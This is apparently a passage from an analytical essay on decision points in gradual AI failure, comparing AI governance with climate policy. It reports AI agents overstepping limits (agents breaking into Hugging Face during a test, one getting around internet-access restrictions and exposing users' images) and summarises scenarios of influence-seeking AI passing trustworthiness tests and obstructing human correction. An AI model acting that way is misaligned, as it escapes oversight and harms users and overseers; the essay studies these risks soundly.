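By the time of Kyoto, people were mainly arguing about how much time was left. People still disagree about whether gradual AI failure is a danger, what anybody would need to decide, and when it would be too late. The accounts of how it might happen are scenarios, so they can't prove that a decision point exists. But they describe a sequence of steps, which a reader can check for a place where somebody could have chosen differently.

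### Measures that stop working

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, begins with a weakness of trial and error. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Nobody can use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning, in which a program improves by testing huge numbers of options against a score, makes measurable goals much easier to reach and does far less for the others. Christiano expects this to lead to a loss of control in roughly five steps:

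1. Companies, police forces and governments hand more of their work to AI systems, which pursue stand-ins for what people want, such as profit, fewer complaints, or laws that appear to help.
2. The stand-ins drift away from the real aims. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them.
3. People notice, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. For a while this works.
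4. The whole arrangement becomes too complex for anyone to correct unaided. People use AI for the corrections too, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure.
5. Large attempts at reform run into the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals, and people lose any real influence over where society is going.

Christiano doubts that there would be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" what has happened. People would get richer for a while, and the early signs would look much like corporate lobbying. If his story contains a human choice, it comes at the third step, when corrections still work. But people would have little reason to do anything drastic then, because each successful correction would suggest that they could correct the next problem too.

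In the second half of the post, Christiano adds a sudden ending. Training favours AI systems that score well, and a system that sought influence for its own sake would score well in order to gain it. Testing for trustworthiness might not remove such systems, because they could learn to pass the tests. Meanwhile, society would come to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and a war or a serious cyberattack might then set off that failure. Everybody would notice the collapse, but the chance to prevent it would have ended earlier, when recovery became impossible, and that point might pass without any visible event. Christiano also warns that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into acting.

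In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, he linked the lost chance to how much work people delegate to AI. Once people have created 100 billion AI workers and given them the world's work, he said, "the ship has sailed". People would have no other way to get the work done, the AI workers could stop them from trying, and nearly everyone active in the world, human or not, would oppose going back. This explains what makes the change permanent more clearly than the written account does. It still doesn't give a date, since 100 billion workers would presumably arrive through many separate purchases.

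### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues instead ask why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. They think voting and shopping are part of the reason, but a larger part is that none of these systems has ever been able to run without people.

| System | Why it depends on people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages and salaries take about 60% of US output, and consumer spending is about 70% of it | Income goes to whoever owns the AI, and workers have less to spend |
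| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out | AI systems produce, select and pass on ideas among themselves |
| States | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate | Governments live on taxes from AI profits and automate offices, police and armies |

States that rely on oil revenue give some idea of what the third row describes. Their governments need less tax from their citizens, who tend to have less say in government.

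Problems in one of the three systems can also worsen the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on changing laws and public opinion so that they can replace more. Even a sensible remedy may only move the problem from one system to another. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. If the government protects people from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they read.

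The early stages of gradual AI failure could bring benefits. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A government that relied on falling wages as a warning sign would therefore recognize the problem very late.

A missed turning point requires that someone could have chosen otherwise, and in this account most people could not. If one manager or country refuses to take a step, a competitor takes it instead. The self-torturer, by contrast, goes too far without any competitors. Only a group large enough to bind its competitors could choose otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues think it is "currently possible to intervene", for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, or restricting what AI systems can own. But they expect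 such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it. They leave the location of any tipping point as a question for research, so they don't say how long intervention will remain possible.

### Small harms and a final shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that familiar harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe without any superintelligent system. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A basic income falls short, partly because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that have lost the public's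 trust can't restore order or cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

In Kasirzadeh's account, the cyberattack destroys civilisation only because years of smaller damage have left it so weak. A historian who named the day of the attack as the turning point would mistake the trigger for the cause. The closest the story comes to a human choice is the dispute over taxes for the basic income, which she mentions in one sentence without claiming that a different result would have prevented the collapse. To prevent such a collapse, she wants a network of oversight bodies to monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. They would raise an alarm when accumulated harm approached a critical threshold. However, she leaves it to later work to set the thresholds, and until someone does, the overseers can't know when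 to raise the alarm.

People make many more decisions in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 post on the blog Windows on Theory by a writer affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard. The writer expects AI to turn out well on balance, but their best guess at how it could go badly is a "hot mess", a combination of many factors with no single event or cause. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, which slows data centre construction. Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government panics and stops the general release of new models, so only the AI companies and the security services have the best ones. China responds with a secret programme of its own. Each side fears the other, until one believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first.

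In this story, officials could easily recognize that a decision was important and still not know what to choose. Many people who worry about AI would welcome a halt to new releases after a terrorist attack, but here the halt helps to start an arms race. The writer compares the process to the First World War, which came from structural causes and a trigger, without anyone intending four years of global war. Even a disaster with no single cause can have several decision points, though, and historians can easily name decisions that mattered in July 1914, such as Germany's promise to back Austria-Hungary.

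By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, splits into two endings depending on whether a company's oversight committee keeps using a suspect AI system or slows down.

### Why people compare AI with climate change

Kasirzadeh uses greenhouse gases to make gradual AI risk plausible. The philosopher Toby Ord had described an existential catastrophe as inherently a single decisive moment, "the point where we failed". She answers that each emission looks minor but the total is dangerous, and that a steady build-up of nuclear weapons works in a similar way. These examples show that small causes can produce a large harm, but not that harms from AI accumulate this way. Her scenario also more closely resembles an ice sheet that weakens for decades and then collapses than ordinary warming, which increases with every tonne emitted and needs no trigger.

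Steve Newman finds encouragement in climate history. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, written around the spring of 2023, points out that solar panels in 1975 cost about 400 times what they cost when he was writing. No government could have made the public rely on clean technology then. People kept working on it anyway, and built organisations that knew both the policy details and the politicians. When Congress was ready for a large climate law in 2022, those organisations could supply much of the text. Newman wants people who worry about AI to start building such organisations now, before they agree on what to ask for.

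Newman gives the named conferences a smaller part in the history. He places the work that mattered between them, including in years when other writers say the chance had already passed. A fair objection is that he describes the success of clean energy better than the state of the climate, since total emissions are still heading for a record in 2026.

Two essays from 2026 take opposite views of the point of no return. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren treats it as the most striking similarity between the two debates, with tipping points in the climate and runaway self-improvement in AI systems. Dahlgren also suspects that both are now mainly problems of political will, because many of the technical fixes are known. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a writer who has spent a career on climate change thinks the climate movement was wrong to fixate on such a point: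 "We built a cliff that wasn’t there." Campaigners had talked about 1.5°C for so long that when 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that they had not lost. The writer thinks that arguments over when artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) will arrive could end the same way.

The same writer warns against waiting for a crisis to force a decision. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the floods in Pakistan in 2022 did not lead to action in proportion to the problem. The writer borrows an explanation from the author Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change needs a crisis, a movement that challenges the people in charge, and ideas ready to replace the old ones. This is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows, except that an organised movement takes the place of a general shift in political mood. By this standard, AI has plenty of ideas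 and a growing number of incidents, but not yet a broad movement.

### Where the comparison holds

Comparing gradual AI risk with climate change is useful only if it helps someone find a decision point. Six differences between the two problems affect whether it does, some making the comparison more useful and others less.

Carbon dioxide is a single, measurable stock, so we can calculate that a freeze at Noordwijk would directly have prevented less than a hundredth of a degree of warming. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of laws, but they admit that there is often no outside reference point for judging these figures.

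The steps may not be equal in size either. Suppose that ten officers must each carry out part of an illegal order, and that each has a 30% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. If n of the ten are human and the rest are machines that always obey, then

chance that somebody refuses = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the chance is 97% with ten human officers, 83% with five, 30% with one and zero with none. The last replacement removes more protection than the first five combined, though each replacement adds one to the count of automated posts. This illustrates why a steady trend in automation could hide a very uneven loss of control, and why the lack of a common measure makes decision points harder to find and claims about them much harder to check.

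Faster change makes decision points easier to identify afterwards but harder to use at the time. Governments that meet once a year have thirty chances to act on a problem that takes thirty years to develop, but only three if it takes three years, so each meeting matters more. People would also learn the result sooner, perhaps while those responsible were still in office, whereas the effect of emissions cuts on temperature takes about two decades to show. Schelling's panel thought in 1980 that people could learn about warming faster than it developed. This proved wrong, even though people had decades to learn.

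AI systems can improve within months, but society may take much longer to hand over control to them. Kasirzadeh's scenario places the collapse in 2040, after more than a decade of damage. If the pace depends mainly on how quickly offices, courts and armies change how they work, gradual AI failure could be nearly as slow as climate policy.

The comparison is more encouraging on the number of decision-makers. Climate change has billions of emitters, while *Notes from the other existential risk* counts a handful of leading AI laboratories and a dozen or two important states, at least for now. Decision points in building AI are therefore easier to find, because a historian could learn who took part and what they knew. But millions of managers, officials and households decide how to use AI, and in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, those are the decisions that weaken human influence.

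Even a short list of decisive actors can mislead. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, though many climate campaigners long regarded it as an obstacle, partly because of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit.

Climate change and AI also differ in how reversible they are, which may matter more than any of this. The warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide is effectively permanent, but people can stop adding to it at any time, and stopping always helps. With AI, the early steps are easier to undo, but later ones could be impossible to undo. A company that lets software choose its suppliers, for example, can go back to choosing them itself. But Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop learning skills they think AI will soon replace, which would leave nobody able to take the work back, and Christiano expects the AI systems themselves to obstruct attempts to do so.

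If people can reverse a gradual AI failure at the start but not at the end, there must be a last chance to reverse it. The warming trend has no equivalent, since in Michael Mann's comparison a driver who misses one exit can always take the next. Newman agrees with Mann that targets such as 2°C are arbitrary, and he thinks most limits on AI are too, except for the threshold at which AI escapes human control. A decision point is therefore more likely to exist for AI than for temperature. It could still be just as hard to find, because reversal might become harder so smoothly that the last chance looked just like the one before, and Newman says that nobody knows where his threshold is.

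More people may gain from continuing with AI than gained from delaying climate policy. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody promised coal would cure cancer, whereas AI developers are pursuing benefits on that scale. Clean energy also eventually became cheap enough to attract buyers who didn't care about the climate, and Newman doubts that safe AI will ever have that advantage over unsafe AI. But he expects safety measures to cost very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy system, and he notes that many people in the AI industry openly admit the danger.

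On balance, the spread of benefits makes decision points harder to find. Accounts of the lost decade can be specific because a few people, such as Sununu, visibly obstructed something others wanted. When nearly everyone involved in a decision benefits from the next step, there may be no refusal for historians to record.

The last difference is that gradual AI failure puts at risk people's ability to understand events and act on them, which they would need in order to notice the failure. Climate history has no close parallel, because the atmosphere doesn't affect how well ministers reason about it. Oil companies did try to confuse the public, but the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii stayed accurate. Christiano imagines laws that seem increasingly effective because AI systems have become better at persuading people that they work. Looking prosperous is also one of the easily measured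 goals, so the statistics that might reveal a problem come under the same pressure. This makes decision points harder to recognize at the time, and perhaps afterwards as well. Danto's historians had to wait for later events before they could judge an earlier one, but he could assume that they would then judge for themselves.

### People who resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for treating the public as onlookers. He focuses on the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh. He finds that both describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, as if a whole society could slide into catastrophe with hardly anyone objecting.

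People have resisted new technology that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and campaigners have gone on hunger strike against its development. Jedlička expects larger conflicts between people who depend on AI for their living and people it has displaced. He also expects the results to differ between countries, because Europe has stronger protections for workers and China has tighter control over its companies.

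Resistance might even come before the technology that people fear. Customers who expect their bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to overtake them may act on that belief while AI is still fairly limited. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity". If it led governments to stop or redirect AI development, the prediction that set it off could turn out to be wrong.

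If he is right, gradual AI failure should contain more decision points than the scenarios suggest, because conflicts produce strikes, laws and elections with dates and known participants. He also gives the example of Britain's railway gauge, a technical choice that lasted. Railway companies had fought over the width of their tracks until Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846. Jedlička thinks that early decisions about training data, or about whether to release AI models openly, could have similarly lasting effects. Such decisions come closer to Capoccia and Kelemen's critical juncture than anything in the scenarios he criticises.

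Some of the criticism is too strong, because several scenarios include resistance or temporary recoveries and still end badly. Kasirzadeh draws her path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for such recoveries. Christiano, whom Jedlička does not examine, expects populist movements for reform and says that some states may actually slow AI development, though he thinks they would fall behind economically and militarily. In the Windows on Theory post, public anger is one of the causes of the disaster.

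Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the old examples might not repeat themselves, because governments with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it became effective. Jedlička mentions this argument and finds it too weak, but the main argument Kulveit and colleagues make leads to a better reply. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a revolt can succeed because soldiers may refuse to fire. The Luddites lived in a country that could not have run without its workers. If AI can do the work and provide the security, people may be just as angry but have much less power.

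Jedlička's idea of anticipation partly answers this, since people who see the change coming can resist while others still need them. The disagreement is then about whether enough people would organise before they lost their leverage. Climate history is not very reassuring. The oil industry was organising within months of the Toronto target, while the school strikes for the climate came thirty years later. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

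### Adaptation without a last chance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is a single opportunity to act that could be missed. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because companies, laws and working habits change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They expect people to adapt throughout, correcting failures as they appear. They argue that the sensible policy is therefore to make society better at absorbing shocks, and that looking for a decisive moment is largely a distraction.

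Climate campaigners once treated arguments for adaptation as surrender. *Notes from the other existential risk* quotes Al Gore, who in 1992 called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008. Poor countries needed help with floods and heat whether or not emissions fell. The essay also cites researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which AI systems get built becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that societies should adapt as well as try to prevent harm.

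Someone who believes in gradual failure can accept all of that and still worry. More time doesn't guarantee that people will use it, as the Windows on Theory writer observes when comparing the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow one to climate change. People also need some power to insist on adaptation. Workers won shorter hours and safer factories partly because employers needed them and politicians needed their votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect both pressures to weaken.

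Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nothing forces people to give up so much control, and that slow change would give them years to notice. The early evidence won't settle the matter, because both sides expect it to look good. Christiano predicts a period in which people find and fix problems, and in the model with rising wages, most workers are better off at first. A more useful test would be to watch organisations that have handed an important decision to AI and been unhappy with the results. If they can take the decision back, and doing so gets no harder each year, that would support the view that AI is a normal technology.

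## Looking for decision points in AI before their outcome is known

Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that people will have time to correct their mistakes with AI. But governments and companies are already making choices that somebody may later call the last chance, and campaigners have to decide how hard to fight over each one before they know how it turns out. The disputes about Noordwijk, Kyoto and Copenhagen suggest four questions to ask while a choice is still open:

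1. Is a specific option before someone able to take it?
2. Would its effect last?
3. Have people said why it will become harder later?
4. What later evidence would show that the moment did not matter?

In October 1983, for example, there was no specific option to choose, because the experts behind two official American reports on warming had found no early policy they thought feasible. The Montreal Protocol had lasting effects, and its members were still strengthening it almost thirty years later, whereas emissions fell in 2020 and then recovered.

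When someone claims that a choice will become harder, asking why helps to tell a warning from a slogan. Politicians who called Copenhagen the last chance were partly trying to put pressure on one another. Ha-Duong and colleagues gave a reason that other economists could check, which was that changing an energy system quickly costs more than changing it slowly.

People need to write down in advance what would show that a moment was unimportant, because hindsight will bias their judgement. In 1979 MacDonald and Woodwell warned about a huge American programme to make fuel from coal and shale. If they had added that the decision about it would matter only if companies built the plants, the programme's collapse a few years later would have shown that the decision was unimportant.

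### The pause letter and the California veto

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter whose more than 31,000 signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to step in if the laboratories did not agree quickly. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to limit the growth of the computing power used in training, and the signatories answered, "That point is now."

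The letter proposed a pause with a threshold and a length, but no person or body could accept it on behalf of every laboratory, and it included no draft of the moratorium that governments were supposed to impose. Neither OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, nor Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, signed the letter, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Inc. Russia reports that Altman complained it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

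A six-month pause in training would have had little lasting effect by itself. The signatories hoped that laboratories would use it to agree on safety rules and outside audits while governments set up regulators, and these measures could have lasted. The signatories described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories but did not explain why a pause would be harder to arrange later. In one respect it became easier, because by 2026 the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown themselves.

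Amodei (2026) still thinks the letter came too early, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to make later systems safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

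Amodei ran one of the companies that would have had to stop, so he is not a neutral judge. His objection also fits some of the letter's proposals better than others. Researchers may need a capable model to study, but nobody needs one to set up an auditor or a regulator. Amodei himself now wants outside evaluators and government testing. People designing those bodies in 2023 would have had to guess what the models of 2026 would be like, though.

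The choice over California's SB 1047 was much clearer. The 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the state assembly passed it 41 to 9. It then needed only Governor Gavin Newsom's signature.

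Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill, objecting in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a model for critical decisions. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors of SB 1047, immediately described the veto as a lost chance. Its director, Teri Olle, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto "forfeits our country's most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI. But in a joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the same group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice called the veto a setback and promised to keep working on legislation.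 CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and expected more work on standards the following year.

The optimists were partly right. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but not to be able to shut a model down. The veto was a real choice by one identifiable person, but it probably only delayed a law by a year and removed some of the bill's stronger provisions.

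### Pledges, pauses and an accord in 2026

Several AI companies have promised in advance to take certain precautions if their models become dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy on such precautions and, Semafor reported, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic's leaders could have kept the pledge, but it is hard to say how much protection was lost by dropping it. In November the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, though no specific incident forced it to. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was mainly to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend.

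Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* treats the delay as real because Anthropic also disclosed it to investors, and false statements to investors carry legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and only Anthropic decides when the work is finished. A public pledge would at least have given outsiders something to hold the company to.

In July, according to Inc. Russia, 1,178 employees of AI companies signed an appeal, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow the most advanced AI if that became necessary. A month earlier, OpenAI had proposed an international organisation with a similar purpose, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

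The signatories of 2023 had asked laboratories to pause, but nobody could agree to that on behalf of them all. The employees instead wanted governments to create a mechanism that did not yet exist, similar to the voting rule that members of the climate convention failed to adopt in 1995. Such a mechanism could affect every later decision, so the July letter may have a better chance of a lasting effect than any single pause, but only if governments respond.

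OpenAI paused training twice. That same month, hundreds of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave both as reasons for the pauses. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and used the time to tighten security and monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

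On 12 September, ABC Color's *Altman afirma que "sería poco aconsejable" sacar OpenAI a bolsa* (2026) reported a *Fortune* interview in which Altman called the Hugging Face attack the main turning point in how OpenAI governs itself. Eight days later, another agent got around the company's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot, exposing users' images. *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) ("After Anthropic, OpenAI also calls for brakes on AI"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, lists this among the incidents that preceded OpenAI's second pause, which covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The incident does not prove Altman wrong, since OpenAI noticed it and responded more broadly than before. But two months was too soon to announce a change of course, for the reason Abbott gives about peaks in the stock market.

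Amodei published his September essay on the day of that report. He gave two reasons why delay would make control harder. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and could outrun people's ability to understand it. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the whole internet. Other people can examine these claims, unlike a bare announcement that time is short.

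He proposed that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits to the pace of AI, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and it promised to. Altman promised to do the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right for "this critical moment". President Trump rejected a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

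On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his own proposal on evaluators. The signatories had more power to decide the matter than any other group in this list, but they adopted an aim without obliging themselves to meet it, much as governments did at Rio. A binding accord was a real alternative only if Trump would have signed one, and his answer to Amodei suggests he would not have.

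### What would show that these moments did not matter

A moment can turn out to be unimportant because the benefit would have come anyway, or because the choice could not have produced it, as Sununu claimed of Noordwijk. Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Moment | Signs that the benefit would have come anyway | Signs that the choice made little difference to the risk |
|---|---|---|
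| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories accept audits and limits later, while people can still control their systems | Lessons from the models of 2023 prove useless for later ones |
| SB 1047 veto, September 2024 | Later laws impose the same duties before any serious accident | Companies obey such laws on paper and change little |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic keeps pausing whenever its safeguards fall short | Rivals reach the same capabilities on the same dates regardless |
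| Pacing the Frontier letter, July 2026 | Governments were already building ways to slow AI | Governments build them but never use them |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Other companies adopt the same safeguards without pausing | Similar incidents continue at the same rate |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Companies had already planned to admit evaluators | Evaluators report problems and companies carry on |
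| White House accord, September 2026 | The signatories already had such controls | A company breaks the accord and nothing follows |

Some evidence is already available. Anthropic has started working with evaluators, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the same access as an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy. This is slight evidence against the importance of the SB 1047 veto, because it suggests that a company can comply with a law without relying on the document the law requires.

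### Thresholds fixed in advance

If people agree beforehand on a measurement that will trigger action, they don't need to recognize the right moment. Quinn advises the self-torturer to do this by choosing a stopping point before the next step looks harmless.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) calls such promises if-then commitments. He admits that companies' early versions were often vague and poorly justified, but defends publishing them because thorough research on AI risk could take decades. He wants critics to ask how often companies revise their commitments, and whether they list open questions and eventually answer them.

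OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability triggered precautions in August. The early evidence about Astra contributed to a pause and better security, but OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers about two weeks later.

The two heads of OpenAI have since proposed a broader system. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman suggest limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies having to prove their safeguards at each new level. They would measure capability largely by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next, then

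perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the improvement models gain from reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculates its figures on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In 1981, the Council on Environmental Quality similarly suggested a ceiling for carbon dioxide without a plan for staying under it.

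A company can also change its threshold as the measurement approaches it. Karnofsky's approach requires revisions, so a revision is not necessarily a betrayal, and Anthropic's February revision may have reflected a reasonable view of its competitors. But a decision to move a threshold has a date and known participants, so thresholds may be more useful for creating decision points than for finding them. Observers can then ask whether the company learned something new or simply found the old limit inconvenient.

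None of these measures would detect gradual failure, because a model's capability does not show how much people have come to depend on it. Detecting that dependence would require measuring whether people can still do a task without AI. A city might run its benefits office without AI for one week a year and stop automating if the staff could no longer cope. But each office might pass such a test alone, even though none could manage if they all lost AI at once.

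### Dated forecasts of which decisions will matter

Forecasters could instead list the important-looking decisions of a given year and publish the probability that each will turn out to matter. Later they would score themselves with a standard formula,

score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability they gave, and o is 1 if the decision mattered and 0 if it didn't. A lower average is better.

Suppose that five of 100 decisions turn out to matter. The table compares three invented forecasters:

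| Forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| 90% for every decision | 0.77 |
| 5% for every decision | 0.048 |
| 50% for ten decisions, four of which matter, and 1% for the rest | 0.035 |

The alarmist does very badly. The forecaster who gives everything 5% scores well but tells nobody where to look. The last forecaster is the most useful, even though six of the ten decisions they highlighted came to nothing and they missed an important one. False alarms far outnumbered correct ones among the diplomatic cables that Risi and colleagues studied, so forecasters need a way to give useful warnings even when most of those warnings turn out to be wrong.

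Amodei's warning is about the 6 to 12 months after he made it, so by September 2027 people should have a better idea whether it was reasonable. But it is a forecast of what AI could do, and even a correct forecast would not show which decision could have changed the outcome.

Scoring whether a decision mattered is harder, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Forecasters would have to rely on observable signs, such as whether a rule is still in force after five years, whether other governments have copied it, and whether companies under the rule behave differently from companies outside it. A useless rule could still last five years and be copied. Forecasters would also miss any decision that looked too routine to include, as the State Department's cable about its policy on hiring gay people once did.

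People with a stake in the outcome will make forecasts too, and a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If enough people believe that a vote is decisive, they will work harder to win it. That may help the campaign, but it makes the forecast harder to score fairly.

### What waiting costs in AI

Climate researchers can use a carbon budget to calculate the harm from delay. AI has no such measure, and the nearest equivalent is an estimate of how long a rule would postpone dangerous capabilities and how much shorter that postponement would be if the rule started late.

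In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve future models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume that companies apply the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

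| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He also estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The postponement happens once, and research continues during it, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. The difference is like that between a single year of low emissions and a policy that lowers emissions every year.

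A simple calculation shows why the starting date matters. If n generations of AI remain before a dangerous one, and companies wait w days after each, they gain nw days in total. To gain G days when k generations have already passed before the rule begins, they need a wait of

w = G/(n − k)

This calculation has the same form as the formula for emissions cuts. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six generations remain once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Gaining a year would then require waiting about 61 days per generation if the waits began immediately, 91 days if they began after two generations, and a full year if they began after five. Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain twelve weeks if it began immediately.

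The calculation treats each wait as lost time, but a company could keep working with its previous model. This is probably part of why Lifland's estimates for the longer waiting period are so much lower. Nobody knows how many generations remain either, and the number may depend on what companies count as a new model.

People also disagree about how much time is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, which would require an agreement with China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible so that governments can negotiate one. Two months is a useful start on Amodei's view but very little on Lifland's, so they could accept the same model of delay and still disagree about whether a 60-day rule would be a success.

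For gradual failure, the relevant cost is what an organisation would have to pay each year to take its work back from AI. A company could estimate the cost of rehiring and retraining its former staff, though this cost might jump when the last experienced people left.

### Whether to name a decisive moment

Naming a decision point can help competitors act together. Each company may want to slow down but fear falling behind the others, and a public proposal with a date lets them all act at once. Altman and Amodei made their promises on evaluators on the same day. Altman's was also specific enough that Mowshowitz could complain a few months later that the companies were not fully keeping it. He could hardly have made that complaint about a general promise to be careful.

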